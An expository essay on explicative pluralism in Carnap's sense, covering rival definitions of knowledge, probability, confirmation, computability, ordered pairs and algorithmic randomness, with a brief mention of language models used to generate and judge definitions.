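# Explicative pluralism: offering several precise concepts for one vague term

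## What it means to offer several precise concepts for one vague term

Explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose better. Economists do this when they define what counts as poverty, and mineralogists do it when they rank the hardness of minerals by which ones scratch which others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the method and gave its standard description, most fully in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explicative pluralism is the view that one vague term may properly have several exact replacements, each better for some purposes and worse for others.

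Carnap's stock example is the word "fish", which in its older everyday use covered whales and seals along with trout. Zoologists needed a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* to distinguish it from the everyday one. A piscis is, roughly, a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, so whales are excluded because they are warm-blooded. Olsson explains in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism* (2017) that zoologists could make many more general statements about this narrower group, such as that its members lay eggs and have gills, paired fins and usually scales. The older usage was not a mistake, and Brun remarks in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) that nobody intended piscis to replace fish at the fish market.

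Carnap called the vague concept the explicandum and the exact concept proposed in its place the explicatum (in the plural, explicanda and explicata). The explicator first clarifies the explicandum as far as ordinary words and examples allow, explaining for instance that the topic is "true" as in "this sentence is true" and not as in "a true friend". The explicator then introduces the explicatum with explicit rules for its use, usually in the form of a definition. Brun distinguishes the word the explicator starts with, which may have several meanings, from the explicandum, which is one of those meanings. This distinction matters when counting explicata.

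### Four requirements and no rule for weighing them

Carnap set four requirements on an explicatum, all of them matters of degree. The first is similarity to the explicandum. People should be able to use the explicatum in most cases where they have used the explicandum, though "considerable differences are permitted".

Olsson uses that "most" to defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers long accepted this definition, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. Suppose someone has strong evidence that Brown owns a Ford and infers that Brown either owns a Ford or is in Barcelona. Brown has no Ford but happens to be in Barcelona. The belief is justified and true, yet few people would call it knowledge. Such cases refute the definition as an analysis of the word's ordinary meaning. Olsson argues that they do no serious damage to it as an explicatum, because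 each requires two improbable events in a row, which makes them too rare to disturb most uses. On Brun's reading, by contrast, an explicatum has to work in the contexts that its purpose makes relevant, so one case can be decisive. An account of hardness on which diamonds are soft, for example, has failed. By that standard, Gettier's cases would still matter to someone whose purpose required distinguishing knowledge from luck.

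Exactness is harder to pin down than it looks. Carnap wanted explicit rules that tie the explicatum into a well-connected system of concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports that he also sympathised with a comparative notion from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. If I(T) is the set of admissible interpretations of an expression T, then U is more precise than T when

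∅ ≠ I(U) ⊊ I(T),

that is, when U keeps some of T's interpretations, loses others and adds none. Carnap held that an explicatum must always be more exact than its explicandum. Brun thinks Carnap's own example tells against him. Piscis might be just as vague as fish and still be the better concept for zoology, because its advantage lies in where the boundary runs. Brun therefore demands only that the explicatum be no vaguer than what it replaces.

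Carnap used "fruitfulness" to mean usefulness for stating general truths, namely empirical laws for empirical concepts and theorems for logical ones. Taken literally, this suggests counting general statements, which nobody can do because any statement can be trivially reworded without end. Olsson interprets Carnap as meaning statements that are plausibly true and have some theoretical importance, and he would broaden the requirement so that legal and ethical concepts can also meet it. Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it to choose between concepts that meet the other requirements about equally well.

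Carnap ranked simplicity last among his requirements but gave no other rule for trading one against another. Olsson concludes that preferring fruitfulness to faithfulness is exactly as rational as the opposite preference. Brun reaches a similar conclusion and adds that scientists have no exact rules for weighing the virtues of rival theories either. He holds, however, that an explicatum must be unambiguous and must not lead to contradictions, whatever its other merits.

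### Why more than one answer can be good

The requirements can conflict. Piscis gained fruitfulness by losing some similarity, and someone who weighed the requirements differently could have chosen another concept. According to Olsson, giving all the weight to similarity leads to something close to the ordinary-language philosophy of J. L. Austin and Gilbert Ryle, who studied how people in fact use words. Giving similarity no weight leads to something that resembles the purest form of epistemic logic, a branch of logic that Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, in which a person knows a proposition if it is true in every possible world compatible with what that person knows. Olsson thinks every requirement must carry some weight, so neither extreme counts as proper explication. There are many options between them. For example, in his 1999 work on the social side of knowledge, Alvin Goldman proposed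 to treat knowledge as plain true belief. This strains ordinary usage because lucky guessers then count as knowers, but the definition is very simple, and Goldman could use it to derive consequences for democracy from what voters know.

People also use the same term for different purposes. Botanical definitions of "berry" exclude strawberries and blackberries and include bananas and aubergines. Brun observes that in a kitchen such a definition is not even approximately about berries. The botanist and the cook need different concepts, so they have no dispute to settle.

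Two precise concepts can serve even a single purpose equally well. Set theorists can define the number two as {{∅}}, as Ernst Zermelo did, or as {∅, {∅}}, as John von Neumann did. These are different sets, so "two" cannot have meant both all along, but either works for arithmetic.

Pluralism draws on Carnap's view that an explicatum cannot be correct or incorrect, because the explicandum is inexact and there is no exact fact for the explicatum to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, compares choosing an explicatum to choosing a language and notes that his method allows different explications of one concept to coexist. But even if no explicatum is correct, it doesn't follow that several are good. One candidate may be better than all the others for a narrow enough purpose, and many candidates are bad for every purpose anyone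 has. The case for several explicata depends on the conflicting requirements and differing purposes, and each term needs its own case.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject" and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so replacing them with clearer problems is progress. Pluralists face a further worry, because two explicata may have drifted away from each other as well as from the explicandum. Brun proposes specifying beforehand which uses of the old concept must survive, but he grants Strawson the cases where the ordinary concept is itself the object of study. *Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) goes further. It ties a word to a whole group of related concepts, an idea with roots in Wittgenstein, and argues that loss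 of topic is then less of a threat than it is to those who replace one concept with a single other concept.

### Several senses, or several definitions of one sense

Olsson distinguishes two cases in which people define the same word differently. In the first, they have picked different explicanda. A dictionary entry for "knowledge" includes the understanding of a subject, the sum of what is known, information held on a computer system, and awareness of a fact through experience. An explicator could start from any of these and reach a different precise concept. Philosophers who argue over whether a belief is justified may likewise have two concepts in mind, one that requires believers themselves to grasp what justifies their belief and one that does not. Carnap made a similar distinction between two concepts that share the word "probability".

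Or they may share an explicandum and arrive at different explicata. Olsson illustrates this with coherence, the way a person's beliefs hang together. Laurence BonJour gave five conditions for it in 1985. A coherent system must be logically consistent. Its coherence rises with its probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs, and falls when the system splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. BonJour said little about how these conditions combine, so if one system has more links and another has fewer anomalies, his account does not settle which is more coherent.

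Paul Thagard's account of coherence consists of seven principles about explanation. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, but coheres less the more additional hypotheses the explanation needs. Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere. Observation reports have some acceptability of their own. Contradictory propositions are incoherent with each other, and so are unconnected rivals that explain the same thing. Coherence is symmetric, and the acceptability of a proposition depends on its fit with the rest. Thagard implemented the principles in code, so a computer can calculate which of two systems is more coherent on particular issues.

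Olsson attributes the gap between BonJour's and Thagard's accounts to their different purposes. BonJour wanted to understand belief systems in general and to defend a person's beliefs as a whole against sceptical attack, and a rough account may be enough for that. Comparing actual belief systems requires an account closer to Thagard's. A critic could dispute Olsson's reconstruction, because Thagard's principles all concern explanation, while BonJour's conditions also cover inference and probability, so they may not have been making quite the same idea precise. Whether they were may have no clear answer, because an explicator can only describe the explicandum informally.

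A second example from Olsson avoids some of that doubt. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is true belief acquired by a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. This tendency could be measured over only the beliefs the process actually produces, or also over those it would produce in nearby possible situations. Peter Baumann prefers to make reliability precise using probabilities, partly because they capture how large the differences between possible worlds are, while rankings by closeness give only an order. He also prefers them partly because natural scientists already use them. That second reason will persuade only people who want their theory of knowledge to be close to natural science. Olsson takes this as a sign that the choice depends on one's purpose.

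He also recognises a plurality of methods, with surveys of ordinary speakers, thought experiments and formal modelling contributing to different parts of one explication.

### Monism, pluralism and eliminativism

Monism about a term is the view that one precise concept is the right or best replacement for it. This view suits how philosophers usually pose questions ("What is knowledge?") and test answers, by looking for a clear case that a definition excludes or a clear non-case that it includes. Someone can be a monist without believing in a uniquely correct definition if they think that one candidate does best across the purposes that matter, or that people who work together need a common standard. Astronomers, for example, had no binding definition of "planet" when new discoveries left them unsure what to call a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that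 excluded Pluto.

Pluralists about a term hold that several of its successor concepts are worth keeping and that none is best overall. Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, list ten cases where they see this view gaining or keeping support, including species, acid, memory and health. They also quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who is inclined to make pluralism the default for most philosophical expressions. A hand-picked list is weak evidence about other terms, and Taylor and Vickers call the induction crude. They put more trust in an explanation of the trend, which is that nearly every definition meets counterexamples, yet many definitions remain useful for the cases that prompted them.

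Eliminativists think people should drop the vague term once its precise successors are in use. They can agree with pluralists about how many successors there are and which are worth having, but they disagree about whether the old word is still useful as a label for them all. Taylor and Vickers think the answer varies with the term and the debate. Haueis rejects the choice between keeping a concept and abandoning it, and sets out three ways to revise a concept in light of new findings.

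The same choice now faces people who build or use language models. A system asked to define "friend" or "game" must return one definition or several, and someone must judge the result. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models revise a single definition in each run. One model instance proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. They acknowledge that not every reader will believe such concepts have an analysis that is accurate once and for all. Judging proved difficult even with one definition at a time. Of the same 60 counterexamples, human raters accepted 32% on average, while the model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted 60%. A set of answers raises a further problem, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies for sets of viewpoints. A system can appear more pluralistic simply by producing more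 of them, including ones that nobody supports. An evaluator therefore has to check both how many of the defensible answers the set includes and how many of its answers are defensible.

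## Separating the senses of a word before defining any of them

Before defining a vague word, an explicator has to decide which of its meanings the definition will replace. Carnap's best-known case is "probability", the subject of his *The Two Concepts of Probability* (1945). *On Inductive Logic*, a technical paper from the same year, states the distinction in a few lines. Probability1 is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which Carnap took to be a logical relation between two sentences. Probability2 is the long-run relative frequency of one property among things that have another, such as the share of births that produce twins.

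### Two concepts called probability

We can tell the concepts apart by what each number applies to. A degree of confirmation applies to a hypothesis together with some evidence, such as the sentence "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" and this evening's weather readings. A relative frequency applies to a pair of properties, such as being a rainy day and being a day that follows a fall in air pressure. Rain in Oslo tomorrow has no long-run frequency of its own because tomorrow happens only once.

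Asking how someone would check the number also helps separate the senses. To find out how often twins occur, people count births. Carnap held that checking a simple statement of degree of confirmation requires no observation, because whether it is true depends only on logic and the definition of the concept.

That may sound odd, but a small example shows how it works. Take two balls, a and b, each either black or white, so that there are four complete descriptions of the pair. Carnap gave each description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and wrote m(s) for the total weight of the descriptions in which a sentence s is true. The degree of confirmation of a hypothesis h on evidence e is then

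c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e),

which is the share of e's weight that falls on descriptions where h is also true. Suppose every description has a weight of 1/4. The evidence that a is black leaves two descriptions open, and b is black in one of them, so this evidence confirms "b is black" to degree 1/2. If b turns out to be white, the calculation was still correct. Whoever made it simply has more evidence now.

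The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon recounts in *Confirmation and Relevance* that Carnap rejected equal weights, a scheme that goes back to Wittgenstein, because it rules out learning from experience. After a thousand black balls, the hypothesis that the next one is black would still have a degree of confirmation of 1/2. Carnap preferred a function he called c*, which here gives equal weight to each possible number of black balls. "Both black", "one black" and "none black" get 1/3 each, so each of the two ways of having one black ball gets 1/6. The evidence that a is black then confirms "b is black" to degree (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3.

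The logical concept of probability had at least two exact candidates, and Carnap later described a continuum of them. The frequency concept has several too. Richard von Mises required an infinite sequence in which the frequency approaches a limit that no rule for selecting places in advance would change. Hans Reichenbach kept the limit but relaxed the randomness requirement.

Carnap had therefore distinguished two explicanda, each with several possible explicata, rather than offering two explicata for a single notion of probability. The distinction gives no direct support to explicative pluralism, because someone can separate two senses of a word and still accept only one explicatum for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap still aimed in 1950 to define one uniquely determined confirmation function.

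The two concepts are easy to confuse because they can have the same value. Carnap imagined 30 observed things, 20 of which have some property, and the hypothesis that a further thing has it too. Suppose the degree of confirmation is 2/3, the same as the frequency in the sample. It is still not a kind of frequency. The sample frequency is an observed fact and belongs to the evidence. The long-run frequency is a different fact, which nobody has observed. It might turn out to be 1/2, and the degree of confirmation on this evidence would still be 2/3. The degree of confirmation can also differ from the sample frequency. If the language has a word for only this one property, c* gives (20 + 1) / (30 + 2), slightly less than 2/3.

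### Whether the theorists of probability were disagreeing

John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys had developed theories of the logical concept of probability, and von Mises and Reichenbach had developed theories of the frequency concept. Carnap called the controversy between the two sides "futile" because he thought they had different explicanda. He considered their theories compatible and thought science needed both. On this diagnosis, Jeffreys could be right that a frequency does not measure how well evidence supports a hypothesis, and von Mises could be right that a logical relation does not describe the statistics of a gas, but neither point would be a good objection unless both sides were trying to define the same thing.

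Reichenbach would not have accepted this division. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he defended what he called the identity conception, on which the supposedly separate logical concept of probability is also a frequency. On his account, to call a hypothesis probable is to place it in a class of similar hypotheses and say how often members of that class are true. This requires only one concept, and it would explain why frequencies are such good guides to confidence. But the right class is hard to choose. A new theory of gravitation belongs to many classes of theories with different rates of success, and for most of them nobody knows the rate. Scientists nonetheless judge that some results support the theory more than others do. If Reichenbach could answer this difficulty, Carnap would not have needed to separate two senses of "probability".

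Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, argues that Carnap himself ended up with only one concept, the logical one. Carnap thought that a baseball fan who puts a batter's chance of a hit at 0.3 seems to be talking about a frequency but really has in mind an estimate of one. He defined such estimates as averages weighted by probability1, the logical concept, and Kaneko infers that he reduced probability2, the frequency concept, to probability1. This seems too strong, because an estimate of a batter's average is not the average itself, and Carnap had described both concepts as "of great importance for science".

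People who agree that there are two concepts may still disagree about which two. David Lewis wrote in 1980 that Carnap "did well to distinguish two concepts", but Lewis would have replaced degree of confirmation with a person's degree of belief, and long-run frequency with the chance of a single event. Carnap also changed his mind about what he was explicating. Sznajder, in *What Is Probability*, finds that most of the interesting changes in Carnap's inductive logic were in how he characterised the explicandum rather than in the formal theory. An explicator may therefore have to revisit the separation of senses long after starting on the definitions.

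### Two senses of "confirm"

Carnap had separated degree of confirmation from frequency, but he had missed an ambiguity in the word "confirm". Someone who says that experiments have confirmed special relativity may mean that the theory is now nearly certain. Or they may mean that a particular result has made it more credible than it was. In the preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), Carnap called these firmness and increase of firmness. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H in the sense of firmness when

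P(H | E) > b,

where b is a fixed threshold such as 1/2. It confirms H in the sense of increase when

P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose a doctor thinks it 90% likely that a patient has an infection, and a test result lowers this to 80%. The hypothesis is still well above the threshold for being firm, even though the result counts against it. A doctor who says that the test "confirmed" the infection is right if the word means that the hypothesis is firm on this evidence, but wrong if it means that the result made the hypothesis more probable. When a screening test raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5%, the result supports the hypothesis but leaves it well below the threshold.

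Carnap admitted in the same preface that his first edition had mixed the two senses. He had used a yes-or-no concept (E confirms H), a comparative one (E confirms H more than E′ confirms H′) and a numerical one (the degree to which E confirms H). Salmon explains that the yes-or-no concept was about increase, while the other two were about firmness.

Karl Popper had illustrated the trouble with a die. The information that a throw came up even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of not getting a six from 5/6 to 2/3. So the information confirms "six" and disconfirms "not six", although "not six" still has the higher degree of confirmation. Popper took this for a contradiction in Carnap's theory. Salmon sees nothing even slightly paradoxical in it, since a probability can fall and still be larger than one that rose.

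### How everything came to confirm everything

An unnoticed ambiguity can also show up as a set of principles that all look true and together imply something absurd. In 1945 Carl Hempel was looking for conditions that any definition of confirmation ought to meet. Three of those he considered were:

- Entailment: if E logically implies H, then E confirms H.
- Special consequence: if E confirms H, then E confirms anything that H implies.
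- Converse consequence: if E confirms H, then E confirms any hypothesis that implies H.

The last of these is the least obvious. It fits the idea, which Hempel (1945) found quite plausible in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, that a hypothesis gains support when a prediction based on it comes true. Let E be any observation and H any hypothesis.

1. E implies E, so E confirms E, by entailment.
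2. "E and H" implies E, so E confirms "E and H", by converse consequence.
3. "E and H" implies H, so E confirms H, by special consequence.

Every observation would then confirm every hypothesis. An example with two dice shows where the argument goes wrong. Let E be "the red die shows an even number" and let H be "the blue die shows a six". The probability of H is 1/6 with or without E, so E has no bearing on H.

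In the sense of increase, the first two steps are fine. Learning E raises the probability of E from 1/2 to 1, and that of "E and H" from 1/12 to 1/6. Step 3 fails because the probability of H doesn't change. In the sense of firmness, with a threshold of 1/2, step 1 is fine, and step 3 relies on a sound principle, since a statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it. But step 2 fails, because E is certain given E while "E and H" has a probability of only 1/6. The argument seems to work only if "confirms" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3.

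The table shows which conditions hold in each sense, assuming a threshold of at least 1/2. It includes one more of Hempel's conditions, that E never confirms two incompatible hypotheses.

| Condition | Firmness (probability is high) | Increase (probability rises) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Holds | Holds unless H was already certain |
| Special consequence | Holds | Fails |
| No two incompatible hypotheses | Holds | Fails |
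| Converse consequence | Fails | Fails |

Two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have a probability above 1/2, but the same evidence can raise the probability of both. For example, a set of measurements may fit several curves and make each more probable, although at most one is correct.

The bottom row is awkward for Carnap, who thought that Hempel had shifted between firmness and increase. Step 2 holds in the sense of increase only because of its particular statements. As a general principle, converse consequence fails in both senses, and *The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation* (1999) proves that this condition and entailment are enough for the absurd result. *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation* (Huber 2007) gives a two-step version. E implies "E or H", so E confirms "E or H". H also implies "E or H", so E confirms H. With the dice, E raises the probability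 of "E or H" from 7/12 to 1 but leaves H at 1/6, so the second step fails in both senses.

Carnap's reading therefore implies that Hempel had some further concept in mind when he considered converse consequence, and Huber objects that Carnap never identified it. Huber instead separates how plausible a hypothesis is from how informative it is. A hypothesis that excludes more possibilities is more informative but less likely to be true. The entailment and special consequence conditions suit plausibility, and converse consequence suits informativeness. On this account Hempel saw that the two aims conflict and gave up converse consequence, so he was not confused.

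Huber's split better explains which conditions Hempel kept and which one he rejected, while Carnap's better explains Hempel's view that a black raven confirms the hypothesis that all ravens are black. *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005)* notes that a single instance cannot make such a generalisation probable, though it might well raise its probability, so Hempel apparently meant an increase in probability there. Both splits may be useful. The absurd result alone implies that the principles do not all belong to one concept, but it does not determine how many concepts there are or where to divide them.

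### Surprises that remain after the split

Separating the senses has drawbacks. Many people want the special consequence condition to hold because it guarantees that evidence for "all swans are white" is also evidence that the next swan will be white. Confirmation in the sense of increase doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) nevertheless describes the condition as "far from sacrosanct".

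Salmon repeats an example of Carnap's in which two pieces of evidence each confirm a hypothesis but together disconfirm it. Ten players enter a chess tournament, and each has an equal chance of winning. The local players are one junior man, two junior women and two senior men. The visitors are two junior men and three senior women. Half of the ten are men, so the probability that a man wins is 1/2. It rises to 3/5 if we learn only that the winner is local, or only that the winner is a junior. But if we learn that the winner is a local junior, it falls to 1/3, because two of the three local juniors are women.

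The word "confirms" means the same thing throughout, even though this result looks like the kind that led to the original split. The surprise is a fact about raising probabilities. Someone who divided the concept again after every unexpected result would draw too many distinctions and explain away a real finding.

### Barring the word

Many suspected ambiguities show up in arguments between people, without any paradox. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a test for these, beginning with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Some onlookers agree about how the man and the squirrel moved but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

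Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary about which they still have more than a verbal disagreement. If reasonable people agreed on that sentence, they would also have to settle at least part of the original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the parties can argue about it directly. If not, the dispute was probably verbal.

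Chalmers suggests labelling the rival definitions in a dispute over "What is X?" as X1 and X2. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom1), and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom2). They may agree about everything that depends on freedom1 and freedom2, or they may still disagree on a point worth arguing about, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom2.

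The test can mislead when a word is so basic that the parties have no other way to state their disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who disagreed about whether an act was good couldn't express their disagreement without the word, even though it could be substantive. Chalmers thinks English has few such words.

The test supports only part of Carnap's diagnosis of the dispute over probability. Without the word "probability", Jeffreys and von Mises could agree that twin births have a fairly stable frequency and that evidence can support a hypothesis. They could still disagree about whether logic fixes a numerical degree of support, and Reichenbach would still hold that any such number is a frequency. The controversy was therefore partly verbal and partly about whether Carnap's logical relation exists, so calling it "futile" was too dismissive. Chalmers, in *Verbal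 Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, also thinks that more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap did.

The same procedure helps catch unnecessary splits. Firmness with a threshold of 0.90 and firmness with a threshold of 0.91 are different exact concepts, but it is hard to think of an argument about confirmation that confuses them. They obey the same general principles and are better seen as two explicata for one explicandum. Firmness and increase deserve separate names because firmness satisfies the special consequence condition while increase does not, and because people who confused them drew false conclusions.

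### Whether splitting a word changes the subject

Splitting a word into senses seems to strengthen Strawson's complaint that explicators change the subject. Someone who asks whether the evidence confirms a theory is now offered two questions, and might reasonably want to know which one they had asked.

Hempel's result supports Carnap's reply that imprecise language causes many philosophical problems. The question of why everything doesn't confirm everything is baffling until the two meanings of "confirm" are separated, and fairly easy afterwards. Carnap also denied that exact languages are parasitic on ordinary ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this idea requires a sharp line between the two, and that precision had developed too gradually for such a line to exist. He gave English no special authority either, since people could have grown up with a very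 different kind of language. These are good reasons not to treat ordinary usage as final, but they don't show that a particular replacement deals with the problem someone started with.

On the whole, separating the senses of a word weakens Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject, because no ordinary concept has been replaced yet. "The theory is likely to be true, given the evidence" and "the evidence adds to the support for the theory" are both ordinary English, and a scientist who has used the word "confirmed" can often say which of them was meant. Defining confirmation as high probability without separating the senses is riskier, because it would change the subject for everyone who meant only that the evidence had added support.

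A defender of Strawson could still ask which of the two senses, X1 or X2, is really confirmation. Chalmers argues that once people agree about all the properties of X1 and X2, the remaining question is how a community uses the word or which concept people ordinarily have in mind. Linguists and psychologists can investigate that, but nothing else in the subject depends on the answer.

This is persuasive when the senses are largely unrelated, but frequency and degree of confirmation are closely connected. People who learn that a bent coin lands heads two-thirds of the time usually become about two-thirds confident of heads on the next toss. Someone who asks what probability is may want to know why a frequency should guide confidence in this way. An explicator who defines both senses well but gives no principle connecting them leaves that question unanswered, and here Strawson would have a point.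 Separating the senses does make the question easier to state, and Lewis later proposed a principle of this kind for degrees of belief and chances.

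## Testing whether one precise concept is enough

An explicator who has settled on one sense of a word may still have several exact definitions of it to choose from. Two definitions may apply to exactly the same things, so that they describe one concept. They may differ only in ways that don't affect what anyone does with the concept. Or they may lead to different results that people care about, which is the only situation that gives much reason to keep both. Mathematics has clear examples of all three situations, because mathematicians can often prove whether two definitions agree instead of comparing them case by case.

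### Definitions that coincide

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to define exactly what it means to calculate a function by following fixed rules that require no insight. Without such a definition, they could show that rules can solve a problem by finding those rules, but they could not prove that no rules can solve it.

Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used equations. A function is general recursive if we can derive all its values from one finite set of equations by substituting numbers and swapping equals for equals. For addition, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 are enough. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which we calculate only by substituting one expression into another. He called a function lambda-definable if some lambda expression yields its values. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape,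 one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions.

By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that the three definitions cover the same functions. The proofs work by translation. Given a set of equations, one can design a Turing machine that searches through the derivations until it reaches the value. Given a machine, one can write equations that describe each step of its run. Because the definitions agree, Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, don't choose a formalism and instead ask readers to imagine a computer with unlimited memory.

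This agreement is evidence for a single explicatum because the definitions had very different starting points. If each had been a somewhat arbitrary way of tidying up a vague idea, they would probably have covered different functions. Small changes to the definitions also don't affect which functions count as computable. For example, a Turing machine with a second tape computes no new functions.

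The proofs relate exact definitions to one another, and none of them involves the informal notion. They therefore do not establish the Church–Turing thesis, which states that the functions these definitions pick out are exactly those people can calculate by following rules. Several definitions can also agree and all be too narrow. The primitive recursive functions are those one can build from a few simple functions by composition and by defining each value in terms of the previous one. They are also exactly the functions computed by programs that fix the number of repetitions of every loop before starting it. Suppose we list all these programs and define a function whose value at n is one more than the nth program's output on n. Anyone could follow this rule, and it always gives an answer, so the function is calculable. But it is not primitive recursive, because for every n it differs from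 the nth program's function at n.

The same trick fails against Turing machines because some never stop, and no general rule identifies which ones. That is reassuring, and the best further support for the thesis is Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in a limited number at a glance and be in finitely many states of mind, so a machine can copy each step. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until he saw this argument.

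Even here, the definitions agree only for some purposes. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to n², while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional to n. Someone who wants to know how long a calculation takes must therefore specify the machine.

Whether one precise concept is enough can also depend on the range of cases. Brattka, Miller and Nies (2011), in *Randomness and Differentiability*, report that many definitions of a computable function on the real numbers between 0 and 1 have also turned out to be equivalent. A weaker notion requires only that an algorithm can compute the function's values at fractions. It covers more functions in general, but among continuous functions that never decrease, the two notions cover the same ones.

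### Definitions that differ only where nobody cares

An ordered pair is two objects taken in a definite order. Mathematicians use ordered pairs for coordinates, relations and functions. The set {1, 2} will not serve, because it is the same set as {2, 1}. What mathematicians need is something that satisfies one condition:

(x, y) = (z, w) if and only if x = z and y = w.

Norbert Wiener showed in 1914 how to build such a thing out of sets, and Kazimierz Kuratowski found a shorter way in 1921:

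- Wiener: (x, y) = {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}
- Kuratowski: (x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}

Wiener's and Kuratowski's versions both meet the condition. In Wiener's, the member that contains the empty set ∅ shows which object comes first. In Kuratowski's, the first object is the one that belongs to both {x} and {x, y}, and the second is the other member of {x, y}, or the same object again if there is no other.

Kuratowski's and Wiener's definitions of an ordered pair differ in other ways. Kuratowski's pair (1, 1) reduces to {{1}}, which has one member, while Wiener's has two. Nobody who used ordered pairs had a view about how many members they have, and no theorem of geometry depends on the number.

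W. V. Quine made this case his model of explication in *Word and Object* (1960). In his view, an explicator identifies what makes a troublesome expression worth keeping and then devises a clear substitute that serves the same functions. Quine called the substitute's other features "don't-cares". Wiener, for him, had devised such a substitute for "ordered pair", not discovered a hidden meaning in the words. Wiener's and Kuratowski's definitions conflict only if we read them as claims about what ordered pairs really are, rather than as two ways to meet the condition.

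Such examples do little to support pluralism. There are two acceptable explicata, as there are with Zermelo's and von Neumann's definitions of the number two, but a textbook loses nothing by adopting Kuratowski's definition of the ordered pair and never mentioning the other. The examples are a problem for someone who believes that exactly one definition must be correct, but not for someone who only wants everybody to use the same one.

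Whether a difference is a don't-care depends on who is using the concept. In a set theory that arranges sets in levels, Kuratowski's pair sits two levels above its components, and Wiener's sits three levels above. In 1945 Quine devised a pair that stays on the same level as its components, because this was more convenient in his set theory. Ordered pairs are unusually easy to test, since everyone accepts one short condition as a complete statement of what they are for. Epistemologists have no such condition for "knowledge", so someone who calls a difference between two definitions of it unimportant will usually have to argue for that.

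### Definitions that differ where it matters

A fair coin tossed forever produces an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Every particular sequence has probability zero, yet some look random and others, such as 000000…, do not. Researchers in algorithmic randomness use computability theory to define exactly which sequences are random.

Three of their definitions are roughly as follows. A sequence is Martin-Löf random, after Per Martin-Löf, if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm can carry out. It is computably random if no gambler with a computable strategy can win unlimited money by betting on its digits in order. It is Schnorr random, after Claus-Peter Schnorr, if such a gambler's winnings, even if unlimited, grow too slowly to outpace any computable rate of growth.

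To make the first definition exact, take a series of sets of infinite sequences, U₁, U₂ and so on. It is a Martin-Löf test if

- a single algorithm lists, for every i, finite strings such that Uᵢ contains exactly the sequences that begin with one of them, and
- a fair coin produces a sequence in Uᵢ with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ.

A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uᵢ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no such test. For example, let Uᵢ contain the sequences with a 0 in each of the first i even-numbered places. Then Uᵢ has probability exactly 2⁻ⁱ, and the sequences that fail are those with a 0 in every even-numbered place.

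The other definitions use a function d, called a martingale, where d(σ) is the gambler's capital after the digits σ have appeared. The bets must be fair, so that

d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1)) / 2.

A gambler who bets everything on 0 at each even-numbered place doubles their money every two digits on the sequences in the example. A sequence A is computably random if d(A↾n), where A↾n is the first n digits of A, stays bounded for every computable martingale d. It is Schnorr random if the ratio d(A↾n) / p(n) stays bounded for every computable martingale d and every computable function p that grows without limit and never decreases.

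Schnorr also found a definition of Martin-Löf randomness in terms of betting. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale whose values an algorithm can approximate from below succeeds on it. Schnorr objected that this definition was not properly algorithmic, because a gambler using such a martingale might never learn how much money they had.

The three classes of sequences are nested, and none of them is equal to another:

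Martin-Löf random ⊊ computably random ⊊ Schnorr random.

These differences show up in ordinary calculus. We can treat a sequence of digits as the binary expansion of a number z between 0 and 1. Henri Lebesgue proved that a function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point, so the exceptions have total probability zero. The exceptions vary with the function, but Brattka and colleagues proved that z is computably random exactly when every computable function of this kind has a derivative at z.

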